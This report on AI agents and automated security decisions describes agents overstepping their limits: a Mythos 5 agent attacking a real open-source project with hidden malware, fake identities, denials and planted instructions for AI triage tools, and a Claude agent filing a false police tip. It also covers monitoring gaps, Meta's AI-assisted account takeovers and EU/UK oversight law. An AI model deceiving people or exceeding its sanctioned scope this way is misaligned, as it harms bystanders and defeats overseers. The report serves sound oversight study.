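AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent must find a protected piece of data. This exercise compared an older range with a new one in 122 runs of seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block hacking. This set-up tests a model's full ability, but the public does not get the models without these filters.

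In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the test's scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs affected one another. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that one Mythos 5 agent left a working access key in public, and that agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol run, found and used it.

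Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. Its instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). After its permitted attempts failed, the agent noticed a machine on the test network contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for a project that the machine might download software from and chose one unrelated to the test. It planned to add malicious code to the project, wait for the machine to install it and then take control of the machine. The faulty instructions only partly explain this behavior, since AISI found that agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

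### The student who spotted it

The agent proposed a change that fixed a real bug but also contained hidden malware. If the maintainer had accepted it, the malware could have reached the project's developers and anyone who later installed the program.

In its summary, AISI credited a human maintainer with catching the code, but the accompanying technical report showed that an unnamed bystander had publicly warned about the change first. Reuters later identified the bystander as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, in a story NDTV ran as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. Demir was looking for projects to work on when he came across the change, and he wrote on the project's page that it contained hidden malware.

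The agent denied this, edited its earlier work to look harmless and used a second false identity to vouch for the code. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Both checks supported his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change.

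Claude helped Demir hold his position, but he was already suspicious when he asked, so the episode doesn't show whether an AI reviewer would have flagged the code on its own. The agent had also hidden instructions on GitHub for the AI tools that some developers use to sort incoming reports, so an AI replacing the maintainer would also have been a target for deception.

Even careful testing involved some risk. When Demir tested a suspicious script, the agent briefly gained control of his isolated environment and set up a search for login details there, but it never retrieved any.

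### The alert at AISI

AISI found out separately. On the morning of 28 July its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

That hour is how long staff took to respond, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. The alert also depended on the agent's use of Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which was incidental to the attack. If the agent had proposed the same code over an ordinary connection, AISI might have noticed much later.

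| Safeguard | Operated by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Software | AISI had switched them off |
| GitHub's sign-up checks | Software | Stopped the agent at first, then let it register |
| GitHub's hold on new contributors | Software, until a person approves | Kept the project's automatic checks from running on the code |
| Review of the proposed change | Demir and the maintainer | Found the malware and rejected it |
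| AISI's network monitoring | Software | Flagged unusual traffic |
| Review of the agent's activity | AISI staff | Recognised the attack and ended the runs |
| Live monitoring of the agents' actions | Nobody | AISI had not set it up |

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading of the transcripts, which record what each agent did. Software can search much more text than people can, but because the agents had been assigned to hack, someone had to judge which attacks were out of bounds. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 samples from earlier tests.

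### A narrow margin

AISI concluded that in several cases agents came close to succeeding and were stopped by human vigilance. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. In this case, the maintainer had to read the code closely and keep objecting while two apparent strangers insisted it was safe. An agent that hid its code better or argued more convincingly might have succeeded.

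People's decisions also made the attack possible. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure this, since the agents had been built and asked to hack. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the case with recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and says the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Willison (2026) was most surprised that AISI had placed no limits on the agents' network access.

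AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is building finer controls over which sites agents can reach. A list of approved sites had been on hold since April because AISI prioritized building harder ranges. The list might not have prevented this attack, because if it included GitHub, which hosts many hacking tools, AISI would also need to block agents from posting there while still allowing downloads.

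AISI also plans to have a second model review each action before it runs. The Hacker News reports that AISI expects this to be difficult, because permitted and forbidden actions in a hacking test look alike. Anthropic's auto mode had similar trouble when it identified dangerous commands but misjudged whether the user had authorised them. A reviewing model would need an exact list of the machines in the exercise.

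### What one incident can show

The incident shows that a person can catch an attack that automated checks have let through. The developers' filters were off, so the incident doesn't show whether those filters would have caught this attack.

The case also doesn't show how often people catch such attacks. Demir came across the project by luck, and nobody knows whether the maintainer would have rejected the change without his warning. News reports of attacks that people stopped are a biased sample because they leave out the attacks nobody noticed. AISI's transcripts reduce this bias because they record both the agents' failures and successes, but they contain very few attempts to deceive people. The main agent sent five file transfers to maintainers, and none achieved the agent's goal. These were not independent tests, but even if they had been, five failures would be consistent with a success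 rate as high as 45%. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is a reason not to expect every reviewer to be as alert as Demir.

In an earlier test, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public library of Python software where new packages do not need a person's approval. Within an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. This gives some support for requiring approval, though two incidents with different targets make a weak comparison.

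On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Anthropic replayed the July incident with its newer models, which began the same attack far less often than Mythos 5. To measure how maintainers respond, researchers could show the malicious change to many of them, with and without the agent's arguments, and have AI reviewers judge it too.

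In August, AISI could not tell whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The transcripts contained evidence for and against this, and AISI had only summaries of the model's reasoning. In follow-up analyses on 23 October, AISI and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had continued its attack after being told that its targets were real. Anthropic called this "a serious failure of alignment".

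AISI had also said it planned to have the evaluation group METR review the incident independently, but its blog listed no such review by mid-November. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model, but Reuters checked Demir's story against archived GitHub messages and emails.

### A false murder tip that went unnoticed

Another agent's unintended action that month went undiscovered for much longer. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It used the page's form to send a tip in which it claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

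Anthropic's instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they did not rule out submitting forms. AISI's agents had a similar gap in their instructions. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told them what they were not allowed to do online.

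No person reviewed the tip before it went out, and a spam filter kept it from reaching investigators. Software limited the harm here, whereas people had done so on GitHub. But the filter also meant that no investigator could question the tip. The email was still in the spam folder when police looked for it in October, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. Police say they would have treated the tip as a lead to assess, not as a fact, if it had got through.

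Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Submitting a form looks like ordinary web use, so there was no obvious warning sign like the Tor traffic at AISI.

The tip was one of several unintended actions Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that submitted a real government form after losing access to its practice copy, and another that exploited a flaw in a university server to finish a calculation. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the required fee. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and says in most cases the model worked around an obstacle instead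 of stopping.

Anthropic's earlier search for cybersecurity incidents shows how an automated review can miss cases. In July, it reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic (2026) later explained that an AI agent had done the searching and had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR's outside review, so that review proved useful before METR had read anything. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

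After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, moved some tests offline and added automated detection. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the new measures blocked every disclosed episode in a check. This is only weak evidence that they would block new kinds of misbehaviour, because Anthropic already knew about these episodes when it introduced the measures.

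Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another classifier, which checks whether a model is trying to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than searching transcripts weeks later, but it might not have caught the malicious code or the false tip, because both agents had internet access by design. A monitor would have had to judge how they were using it.

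## Meta's automated privacy reviews and account support

The agents in those incidents were carrying out tests and internal tasks, but companies also use automated systems to make everyday security decisions about their customers. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has let such systems decide whether a new feature puts users' privacy at risk and whether someone locked out of an account may reset its password. Staff used to make nearly all the privacy decisions. Account recovery already relied partly on an automated ticketing system before Meta added an AI assistant.

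### The duty to review every change

In July 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to settle charges from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about who could obtain their data and had failed to run a reasonable privacy programme, in breach of a 2012 order. The settlement took effect in April 2020 through the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

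Meta must now review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and record how it decided to reduce them. An independent assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* summarises the review requirement without specifying whether a person must do the review.

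Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's privacy reviews. Product updates could not reach users until risk assessors had approved them, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), which draws on internal company documents. The assessors debated how a change could be misused or have unintended effects. Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, Protti, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start.

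It is not known how many risks the human reviewers missed. The independent assessor's first report, covering October 2020 to April 2021, found that the privacy programme had its foundations in place but still needed substantial work. The FTC blacked out the findings on privacy review in the public version. Meta objected in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year agreement. That is a fair point about the programme's later quality, but there is still no public baseline to compare the automated reviews with.

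### A questionnaire in place of a discussion

In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them. The team checks that it has met those requirements before launching the product.

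Suppose a team wants Instagram to suggest friends to people who have visited the same places. A human reviewer might ask whether a violent former partner could use the suggestions to find someone, even if nobody on the team had considered it. The team could answer every question about location data and consent truthfully without mentioning that danger. Unless the AI identified the danger itself, it would return its standard requirements for location data and treat a new kind of risk as routine.

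Staff still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those where the team wants more advice. But manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. This form of escalation has an unusual weakness because the people who want to launch the product choose what gets a manual review, whereas in Microsoft's phishing trial and Yan's experiment an AI chose which cases a person would see. The product team must also recognise a risk as new before they can ask an expert about it, and recognising new risks was a large part of the experts' job.

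Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", but the internal documents show that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep making decisions about products and user data in the European Union, which may partly protect users there from the change.

### Speed, consistency and incentives

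Protti argues that automated reviews apply the same standards to every project and keep up with hundreds of changing data protection laws. They can also flag problems while engineers are still writing the code, when changes are easier to make. Experts then have more time for new and high-impact cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much. She also said that people must keep checking the AI's work.

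Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objects that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger says some past self-assessments became box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Krieger left before the new system arrived, but even an excellent AI could reach the wrong decision if a hurried team gave it incomplete answers. According to Protti, the system also scans product proposals for potential issues and gaps in the code, which could catch some of what a team leaves out.

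Another former employee called faster reviews almost "self-defeating", because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems that the company should have taken more seriously. This supports more careful review, but it is also evidence against the old system, since human reviewers had presumably approved many of those launches.

The privacy group EPIC argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI cannot assess such risks accurately because the work requires expertise in several fields at once. People could have said the same about de-identification or hacking, where AI now does well. Meta has the records to test the claim fairly by giving the AI and human reviewers old projects with known outcomes and comparing what each missed.

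### Fewer reviewers and no published error rates

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Insiders said most of the affected staff reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the New York Times. In a memo to staff, Protti wrote that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Protti also wrote that Meta no longer needed as many roles in some areas, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The remaining experts may have more time for each difficult case, but only if their routine work fell by more than their numbers did.

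By March 2026 Meta had widened the programme to cover safety and security as well as privacy. Protti writes that in most cases the AI does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy. It is unclear whether an expert checks each decision before launch, which would be human-in-the-loop oversight, or only some decisions afterwards, which would leave the AI acting alone on most projects. In 2025 Meta told NPR that it was auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed, which sounds like the second arrangement.

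Meta has not published the results of those audits. Protti (2026) calls the programme's results "clear" but gives no error rate for the AI or for the staff who previously did the work. The closest NPR's report comes to a performance claim is Meta's statement that language models were outperforming people in some policy areas of content moderation, which is a different task.

As with de-identified notes, a small sample without errors would not be very reassuring. If Meta automated 18,000 reviews a year and auditors found no serious mistakes in 300 chosen at random, as many as 180 of the 18,000 could still contain one. Auditors who read only the questionnaires would also miss anything the product teams had left out, so they would need to look at the products themselves.

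Regulators have not filled the gap. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta went to court to block the proposal, and an appeals court allowed the challenge to proceed, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. In November 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the court or the FTC controls the $5 billion settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The dispute began two years before NPR reported the automation plan, so it does not show what the FTC thinks of automated reviews.

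In August 2026 a judge approved a separate settlement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children and teenagers. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and publish summaries, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026). The settlement covers youth safety measures, such as time limits for teenagers, and not the automated privacy reviews, but the published summaries are an example of what more openness could look like.

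### Instagram accounts handed to strangers

Meta also promoted AI as a way to protect accounts. In a March 2026 blog post, it said its AI support system could prevent takeovers by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which might look harmless to a human reviewer (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*, 2026).

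At the end of May, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They posted pro-Iranian images on both, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Attackers also took short usernames, which collectors buy at high prices.

The assistant was allowed to start a password reset and have the link sent to an email address the user supplied in the conversation. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not properly check whether that address belonged to the account. A stranger could therefore receive the link, choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent by text message. They could then potentially read private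 messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth.

Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). This is an upper limit because it counts accounts without two-factor authentication whose passwords were reset through the tool and which an outsider had probably entered, and some of the people who entered them may have been the real owners. The notice dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

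On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched off the assistant and cancelled the reset links that the faulty route had produced. It then made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity and choose new passwords. Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the assistant and to look for similar faults in its other services.

Some users said the takeovers continued after Meta declared the problem solved. The software researcher Jane Manchun Wong reported losing an account that had two-factor authentication, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. Others claimed that Meta had removed only a button and left the underlying route open. These reports are unconfirmed and conflict with Meta's letter and with the attackers' statement that two-factor authentication had stopped them.

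### Persuasion or a missing check

Meta maintains in its letter that the assistant "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate part of the code. If so, the attackers did not need to deceive the AI, because it was allowed to carry out their request and the software behind it failed to block them. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, focused more on the AI itself, telling Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery.

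The same fix works under either explanation. Ordinary code can compare the address in the request with the one on file and refuse to send the link if they differ. No argument can change the result of that comparison, so it protects the account even if the assistant is gullible. But it also refuses owners who have lost access to their old email address, who are among the people who most need help. A person or system still has to judge their cases on other evidence, which makes persuasion a serious risk.

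Privacy review has a milder version of this problem. Both systems act on information from someone who wants a particular outcome, such as a stranger asking for a reset link or a product team hoping to launch. The team is unlikely to be malicious, but it can learn which answers lead to fewer requirements. The best protection for both systems is to check the information against something the applicant doesn't control, such as the account's records or the product's code.

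### Would a human agent have done better?

A support agent using the same faulty reset tool might also have sent the links. Agents would have noticed the problem only if their screens showed the address on file or if they had to compare the two addresses themselves. Goldin gives no figures but says attackers also trick human staff into giving them access, which is a reason not to assume agents would have refused.

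However, people and software tend to make mistakes in different patterns. Suppose each human agent falls for a fraudulent request 5% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose any given trick has a 1% chance of fooling the automated system, but if it works once, it works every time.

| Attacker's aim | Human agents | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Take one particular account in 20 attempts | 64% chance | 18% chance |
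| Take 1,000 accounts, one attempt each, after finding a trick that works | About 50 taken | All 1,000 taken |

With these invented rates, the automated system is safer for a celebrity targeted by one attacker who keeps contacting support, since repeated attempts eventually reach a careless human agent. It is much more dangerous for everyone else once a working trick circulates, as this one did on Telegram. An attacker can exploit a missing check in the code every time, whereas a purely verbal trick might work only some of the time because language models vary their replies.

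The human agents' refusals would also have served as a warning. In the example, the agents turn down about 950 of the 1,000 requests, and some agents would probably report a sudden increase in strangers asking for access to other people's accounts. A system that approves every request produces no refusals to investigate. Meta could get a similar warning from software that counts how often reset links go to unfamiliar addresses.

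The slowness of human agents would have protected accounts less than it seems. At ten minutes per request, about 14 agents working 40 hours a week could have handled 20,225 resets in 44 days. Slowness also harms genuine users. Before the assistant existed, recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks, according to the security blog Cybersecguru, quoted by Krebs on Security. Some owners presumably gave up, and losing an account this way is also a failure, though it does not appear in any breach notice.

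Software without AI can also make errors on this scale. Messenger Kids, Meta's messaging app for children under 13, was supposed to connect them only with contacts their parents had approved. According to the FTC, its Android version failed to check everyone in some group chats from June 2018 to July 2019, so children could exchange messages with people their parents had not approved. A missing check keeps causing the same error until somebody finds it, whether or not the software includes a language model.

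A proper comparison of the assistant with human agents would need the share of fraudulent requests each approved and the share of real owners each turned away. Meta has not published these figures or the total number of requests the assistant handled, so a miss rate cannot be calculated from the 20,225 takeovers.

Under the FTC's order, Meta should also have reviewed the assistant's privacy risks before launching it. Meta's letter does not mention such a review, so outsiders cannot tell whether a person or an AI assessed the tool, or whether the assessment covered what would happen if a stranger supplied the email address.

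## Human involvement required by European and British data law

Meta's support assistant let strangers into other people's accounts. Security software can also lock out the rightful owner, and European rules on automated decisions mainly address this second kind of error.

The EU's main law on personal data is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Its Article 22 restricts the decisions that software may make about people on its own. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems. Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. None of these provisions requires an organisation to compare its error rates with and without human review.

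### A locked bank account

Suppose a bank's software gives every login a fraud score and locks the account if the score is too high. Late on a Friday it locks out a customer travelling abroad, and she can't pay her hotel bill.

Article 22 applies to a decision based solely on automated processing that has a legal effect on the customer or affects her to a similar degree. Locking her account is a decision, and nobody at the bank took part in it. Whether the effect is serious enough depends on the details. It probably is if the lock keeps her from her salary for two weeks, but probably isn't if she can clear the lock in a minute with a code sent to her phone.

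Most of the security decisions considered so far would fall outside Article 22 because they concern files or machines. Blocking an email attachment or disconnecting a laptop rarely changes anyone's rights or livelihood, but dismissing an employee because software linked them to a leak would do so.

Where Article 22 does apply, the bank can leave the decision to software only if the decision is necessary for its contract with the customer, she has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. An explanatory passage in the GDPR mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service as possible purposes of such a law, but the bank's own security policy is not enough. For sensitive data, such as health records or fingerprints used to identify someone, the bank would need her explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

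These exceptions allow AI to act alone, but the customer can then give her side of the story, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. This suits fraud checks quite well, since the software can stop a thief at once and a person can reopen the account later.

How much the review helps depends on the reviewer. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial cleared 46% of the planted false alarms and 12% of the real phishing emails. If the bank's software locked out 1,000 genuine customers and 90 thieves, and all of them appealed, reviewers with the same rates would restore access to 460 of the customers and about 11 of the thieves. The bank's reviewers might do better than the phishing analysts, because customers can explain their behaviour, for example by saying they are on holiday. But thieves can also tell a convincing story, so the right to appeal gives them another way to get into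 accounts.

Article 22 gives little protection to customers whose accounts the software wrongly left open. The GDPR separately requires appropriate security for personal data, but its general security principle does not specify whether people or software should provide it.

### More than a token review

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm every lock. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 rule this out if the employee merely approves whatever the software proposes. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* that human involvement must be more than a "token review". Under the guidelines, the reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

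A Dutch court applied this requirement in a case brought by four Uber drivers, whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org. Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

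In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Some of the drivers were suspected of taking detours to inflate fares. Uber told Reuters that such suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated an account without human review (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The authority disputes the claim about human review for some drivers with low ratings. Uber has appealed, so the courts may still reduce or overturn the fine (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

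### When the score is the decision

A score can count as an automated decision even if a person or another company takes the final step. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, established this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave her only a broad outline and argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

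The German court handling the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the customer could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to explain its score and the bank generally couldn't.

By the same reasoning, a fraud score that a bank buys from a supplier might count as the decision to lock an account if the bank's employees lock nearly every account scored as risky. But the judgment concerned credit, and it set no percentage above which reliance on a score becomes too strong.

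A percentage would be a poor test anyway, because a high approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewers are careless or the software is usually right. The same is true of approval rates for Claude Code's permission prompts.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns how a system is designed and supplied, not individual decisions. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

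- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 generally does not require a person to approve each output. An AI could act alone while someone monitors it, as long as that person can step in.

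Being able to stop a system helps only if someone notices the problem. When the UK AI Security Institute's agents attacked a real software project, staff stopped every run within an hour of an alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier.

Being aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard against it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their other instruments were always accurate, yet they followed most of the automated aid's wrong instructions. Article 14 would improve accuracy more if it required providers to measure how often overseers catch the system's errors.

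The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to pick a wanted person's face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Suppose each checker confirms 90% of correct matches and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, two checkers together confirm 81% of the correct matches and 4% of the wrong ones. The rule therefore protects innocent people, but it also makes operators miss more of the people they are looking for. It protects innocent people less if the same blurred image misleads both checkers. An operator could make the checks more independent by mixing in pairs of faces that the system had not matched, so that the checkers couldn't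 assume every pair was a likely match.

### Which security systems are high-risk

The AI Act does not treat security software as a single category. As adopted in 2024, it classes the main types like this:

| System | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | High-risk |
| Biometric check that only confirms a user is who they claim to be | Excluded from the biometric category |
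| Biometric system used solely for cybersecurity or data protection | Not high-risk, according to the Act's recitals |
| Safety component of critical digital infrastructure | High-risk |
| Component used solely for cybersecurity | Not a safety component, according to the recitals |
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk |
| Detection of financial fraud | Excluded from the credit-scoring category |
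| Monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour | High-risk |

The recitals are explanatory passages that help courts interpret the law. On this reading, the alert-sorting agents and phishing filters described earlier would usually fall outside Article 14. So would the bank's fraud check, even though locking an account could still breach Article 22.

Software for detecting data theft by employees is harder to classify. It is meant for cybersecurity, but it may also monitor and evaluate how staff behave. A company that used the software's scores to discipline people would have more reason to treat it as high-risk than one that used them only to block file transfers.

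Article 14 does not apply to any of these systems yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include all the high-risk entries in the table. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, an earlier compromise text proposed the same dates because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

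### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The CJEU reads the present wording as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The Commission wanted to present automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions. Member states' governments appear to have resisted this. Their first compromise seems to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

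A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents those governments, still included another part of the proposal. Under this explanatory passage, a company could rely on automation for a decision necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made the decision instead.

Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied this change to the Uber drivers' case. They concluded that it would have made it easier for Uber to argue that it needed automated fraud detection, because a human alternative would no longer be enough to defeat that argument.

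The change would probably matter less when a bank urgently locks an account than when it permanently closes one. At three in the morning, a bank can already argue that waiting for an employee would let the thief empty the account. It can't make that argument for permanently closing the account a week later.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Parliament was still discussing the package in November, so Article 22 still applies in its original form.

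### Britain's different starting point

Britain has already relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox calls this a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

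Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone.

The main difference from EU law is that a British bank no longer has to show that it has the customer's consent, or meets another of the EU's exceptions, before locking an account automatically. It must still tell her about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks for it. She would have similar rights in the EU.

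Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including voice data used to identify customers in a fraud check. The Act also created a new legal ground that lets companies use personal data for purposes such as preventing crime without weighing their interests against each individual's. A bank that relies on this ground cannot make significant decisions by automation alone. It would need a different ground for an automatic lock.

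Before the Act passed, the Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill would remove an existing right for every decision that did not use sensitive data. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could settle doubtful cases or lower the standard.

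The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A person who could object but never does would therefore be enough to keep a decision out of that category. Police forces don't have to tell someone about an automated decision, or let them contest it, if they need an exemption to protect an investigation, for example. In those cases, a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

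### Ben Green's objection

The most direct challenge to such laws is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies and argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Requiring it anyway makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt. When the system causes harm, its vendor and the agency using it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

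The experiments described earlier support much of the first step. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and the people reviewing British government documents did no better than guessing when they worked alone. But the university's security analysts knew that students often set up network tunnels, which the AI had no way of knowing. People can correct an AI when they have relevant information it lacks, so Green's claim is too broad if it means review never works.

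The claim about blame is harder to test. The GDPR makes the organisation responsible for following data protection principles, and the Dutch authority fined Uber rather than its reviewers. That limits how far a company can pass legal responsibility to employees, though it may still discipline someone who approved 200 locks in a shift and got one wrong.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly anticipates the objection that human oversight can excuse a bad system. It presents oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which helps only if regulators enforce those requirements. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complained that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is checking it.

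Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review before adopting the algorithm. Publishing everything would help attackers, so security teams could instead give an independent assessor their reviewers' miss and false-alarm rates.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

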